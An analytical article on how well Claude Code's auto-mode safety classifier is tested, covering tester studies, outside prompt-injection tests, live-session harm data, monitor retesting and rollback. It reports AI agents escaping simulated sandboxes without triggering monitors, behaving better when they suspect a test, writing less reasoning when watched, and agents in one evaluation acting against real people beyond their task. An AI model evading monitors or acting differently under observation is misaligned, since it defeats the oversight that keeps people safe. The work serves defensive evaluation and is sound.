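| August 14 | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans |

By November 12, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended runs, agents built with Anthropic's developer kit and the configuration for US health data still started in manual mode.

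During auto mode's preview, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that it might allow some risky actions and block some harmless ones. Before making it the default, the company tested whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts. This standard is relative and sets no maximum miss rate. An absolute standard would be hard to justify now because, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

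Less published evidence supports the October extension than the August one. Anthropic says its findings helped strengthen auto mode across its products, but it published data only on Claude Code. In other apps, an agent may be more likely to send an email than to delete a code branch. Some early users were especially cautious about actions like sending email. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes a manager at Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at Nuro switched back to manual approval when Claude reviewed colleagues' code on his behalf.

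### Do people catch dangerous commands?

To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's actions. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

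The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89.0%. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier missed, so combining their blocks would have raised the total only to 89.6%.

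The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the setting might explain part of it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. Developers may be more careful with their own projects, particularly when a command could damage a live database. To match auto mode, they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, which seems unlikely for the average user but possible for a careful one.

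There is other evidence that people approve prompts out of habit. In the study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of this decline. In real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Most prompts are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they may reject a plan only because they prefer another design.

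Many users had already stopped reviewing actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some shell commands automatically. Auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who skips every check, but Anthropic wrote in March that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

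The study measures how often the checker misses dangerous commands, but Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the harmless commands in these sessions. That rate matters because a checker that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. The 89% also applies to commands chosen for being clearly dangerous, so it is weaker evidence about overeager actions.

### Apollo Research's attacks

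In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, attempts to send data out and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received.

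On that separate set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result for the separate set is better evidence that the changes generalise, because the 7% was measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. But the separate set came from the same company and project as the shared attacks, so its attacks may resemble them. The measurement by He and colleagues could show how many strategies the two sets have in common.

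Anthropic also doesn't report the classifier's false-positive rate before or after the changes. The extra information probably made the classifier more accurate, but it would also miss fewer attacks if it just flagged more often, and the published figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

### 720 injection attempts without a success

Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested Claude Code against 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not received. It ran each one ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Outside the test, a successful attempt would have caused serious harm, such as fraud or data theft.

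The lack of any successful attack in 720 attempts is good evidence that the whole system resists these attacks, but it shows little about how much auto mode contributes. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce an average of 0.65 successes, and there would be a 52% chance of seeing none even if auto mode did nothing. If there were 720 attempts for each of the three models, the total is 2,160, and the chance of seeing none is still 14%.

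The result is also less certain than 720 attempts would suggest, because the ten attempts at each of the 72 scenarios are not independent. If the scenarios are a random sample of their kind, up to about 4% of that kind could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence.

The same test was more informative about OpenAI's Codex because its model was easier to hijack. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. The review therefore appears to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Neither product used its maker's browser extension, which may have additional safeguards.

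*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) had a similar problem with a different guard. Its agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, proposed nothing harmful in 288 episodes, even without the guard, so the experiment couldn't measure the guard's effect. A tester can avoid this by using an agent that is easier to hijack, or by giving the detector records of an agent misbehaving, as Apollo did.

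### Harm in live sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A language model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

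These users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience, type of work or the value of what the agent could damage. Developers who work on live systems might prefer manual approval because mistakes there do more damage. That would raise the rate of serious harm under manual approval even if both modes were equally safe.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally dangerous modes appear different. Suppose manual and auto mode each have 10,000 sessions, of which 20 contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 20 in each mode. If they also flag 297 harmless manual sessions and 813 harmless auto sessions, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 20 / 317 = 6.3% for manual mode and 20 / 833 = 2.4% for auto mode. Anthropic reports neither the number of flagged sessions nor the share of all sessions that it flagged, so readers can't rule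 this out.

A per-session comparison may also be unfair to auto mode. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto sessions contain more actions, they have more opportunities for harm.

At Gusto, one of the customers, about 10% of session transcripts contained a blocked action. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce a similar figure. At the 0.4% false-positive rate from March, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Someone would have to review the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

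Anthropic ran or commissioned all four tests, chose which results to publish, and benefits when customers adopt auto mode. Outside companies designed the attacks in two of the tests, which makes those results more credible. Independent studies by Ji et al. and Yang et al. found much higher miss rates, but they used deliberately ambiguous requests.

A better comparison would run auto mode in shadow mode while developers approve actions by hand on their own projects. Auto mode and the developers would judge the same real actions, and reviewers who didn't know either decision could label those actions afterwards. This would need a lot of traffic because dangerous actions are rare, but it would avoid the artificial setting and the differences between users.

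### Agents that suspect a test

In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This finding comes from the research behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), as reported in Chinese by 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

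Anthropic's audit found that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested shaped a choice it made in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

If an agent suspects it is being tested, it may deviate too rarely for the test to measure an objective monitor's miss rate well. If the agent deviates in 34 of 100 test runs and the monitor catches every case, we can be 95% confident that the monitor's true miss rate is below about 8%. If the agent deviates in only 7 runs, the monitor could catch them all and still have a miss rate of up to about 35%, at the same confidence level. These deviations may also differ from those in real use, since they come from runs where the agent either failed to recognise the test or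 thought the action acceptable.

Recorded deviations from real sessions avoid much of this problem, because the agent can't change what it has already done. Shadow mode also helps, as long as the agent has no sign that the traffic is unusual. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning need extra care, because OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, 凤凰网科技 reports. If agents will know about the monitor in normal use, testers should tell them about it in the test too.

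### When to test again

A change to the model behind an agent is a strong reason to retest the detector, even if the detector hasn't changed. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

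Other changes should also prompt a retest:

- The developer changes the detector's model, prompt, rules or threshold.
- The agent gets a new tool, reads a new format or starts working in another language.
- The operator adds a second detector that changes what the first one reads.
- A person finds a serious case that the detector missed, or red teams publish a new kind of attack.
- The share of flagged traffic changes without a known reason.

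Detectors that compare an agent with stored examples of its normal behaviour also need new examples when the agent changes.

Products can change faster than anyone can repeat a full evaluation. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code in July, and by November 12 the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* described version 2.1.322. OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's automatic review before Anthropic published the comparison. As a practical compromise, operators can run a small, fixed set of tests on every version and repeat the full evaluation when a model or a major rule changes. The fixed set should include past incidents, but operators also need fresh attacks, because developers will eventually tune the detector to any set they use repeatedly.

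Routine measurements can reveal a problem between evaluations. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists request counts, delay and counts of errors caused by faulty requests. These figures show whether the guardrail is running, but not whether its decisions are correct. The flag rate is more informative. At about 10,790 flags a day, chance alone would usually move the count by about 200 either way, or somewhat more because false alarms come in clusters. A sudden drop to 5,000 deserves as much attention as a rise to 20,000, since a new data format may have stopped the detector from reading part of the text.

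### When to roll back

The right rollback depends on what went wrong. If false alarms are stopping too many tasks, the operator can restore the previous version or threshold, or return the detector to shadow mode. Shadow mode removes the detector's protection, so it is safe only if permissions or human approval still limit the harm.

If the detector has missed something serious, the operator should restrict the agent rather than switch off the detector, which would make matters worse. For example, the operator could block the agent from sending email outside the company or require approval for each message. Returning to manual approval for everything may not help much if users approve prompts out of habit. Manual approval makes more sense for a few serious actions, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Administrators can also turn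 auto mode off for their whole organisation, but Anthropic's August announcement specifies no result that would lead the company to reverse the default.

AISI's response to an incident in its own testing is a useful model. After agents in a cybersecurity evaluation went beyond their assigned task and took action against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations of this kind. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) lists three changes the institute had committed to before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs evaluations. AISI made the changes and announced on October 1 that it could resume most evaluations.

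An operator can set similar conditions before launch, when there is no pressure to keep a popular feature running. For the office assistant, the operator might decide to restore the previous detector if false alarms stop more than 2% of tasks in a day, and to suspend outside email after one confirmed leak of an attendee list. The assistant could send outside email again once a new version of the detector catches that leak and a set of similar cases that its developers haven't seen.
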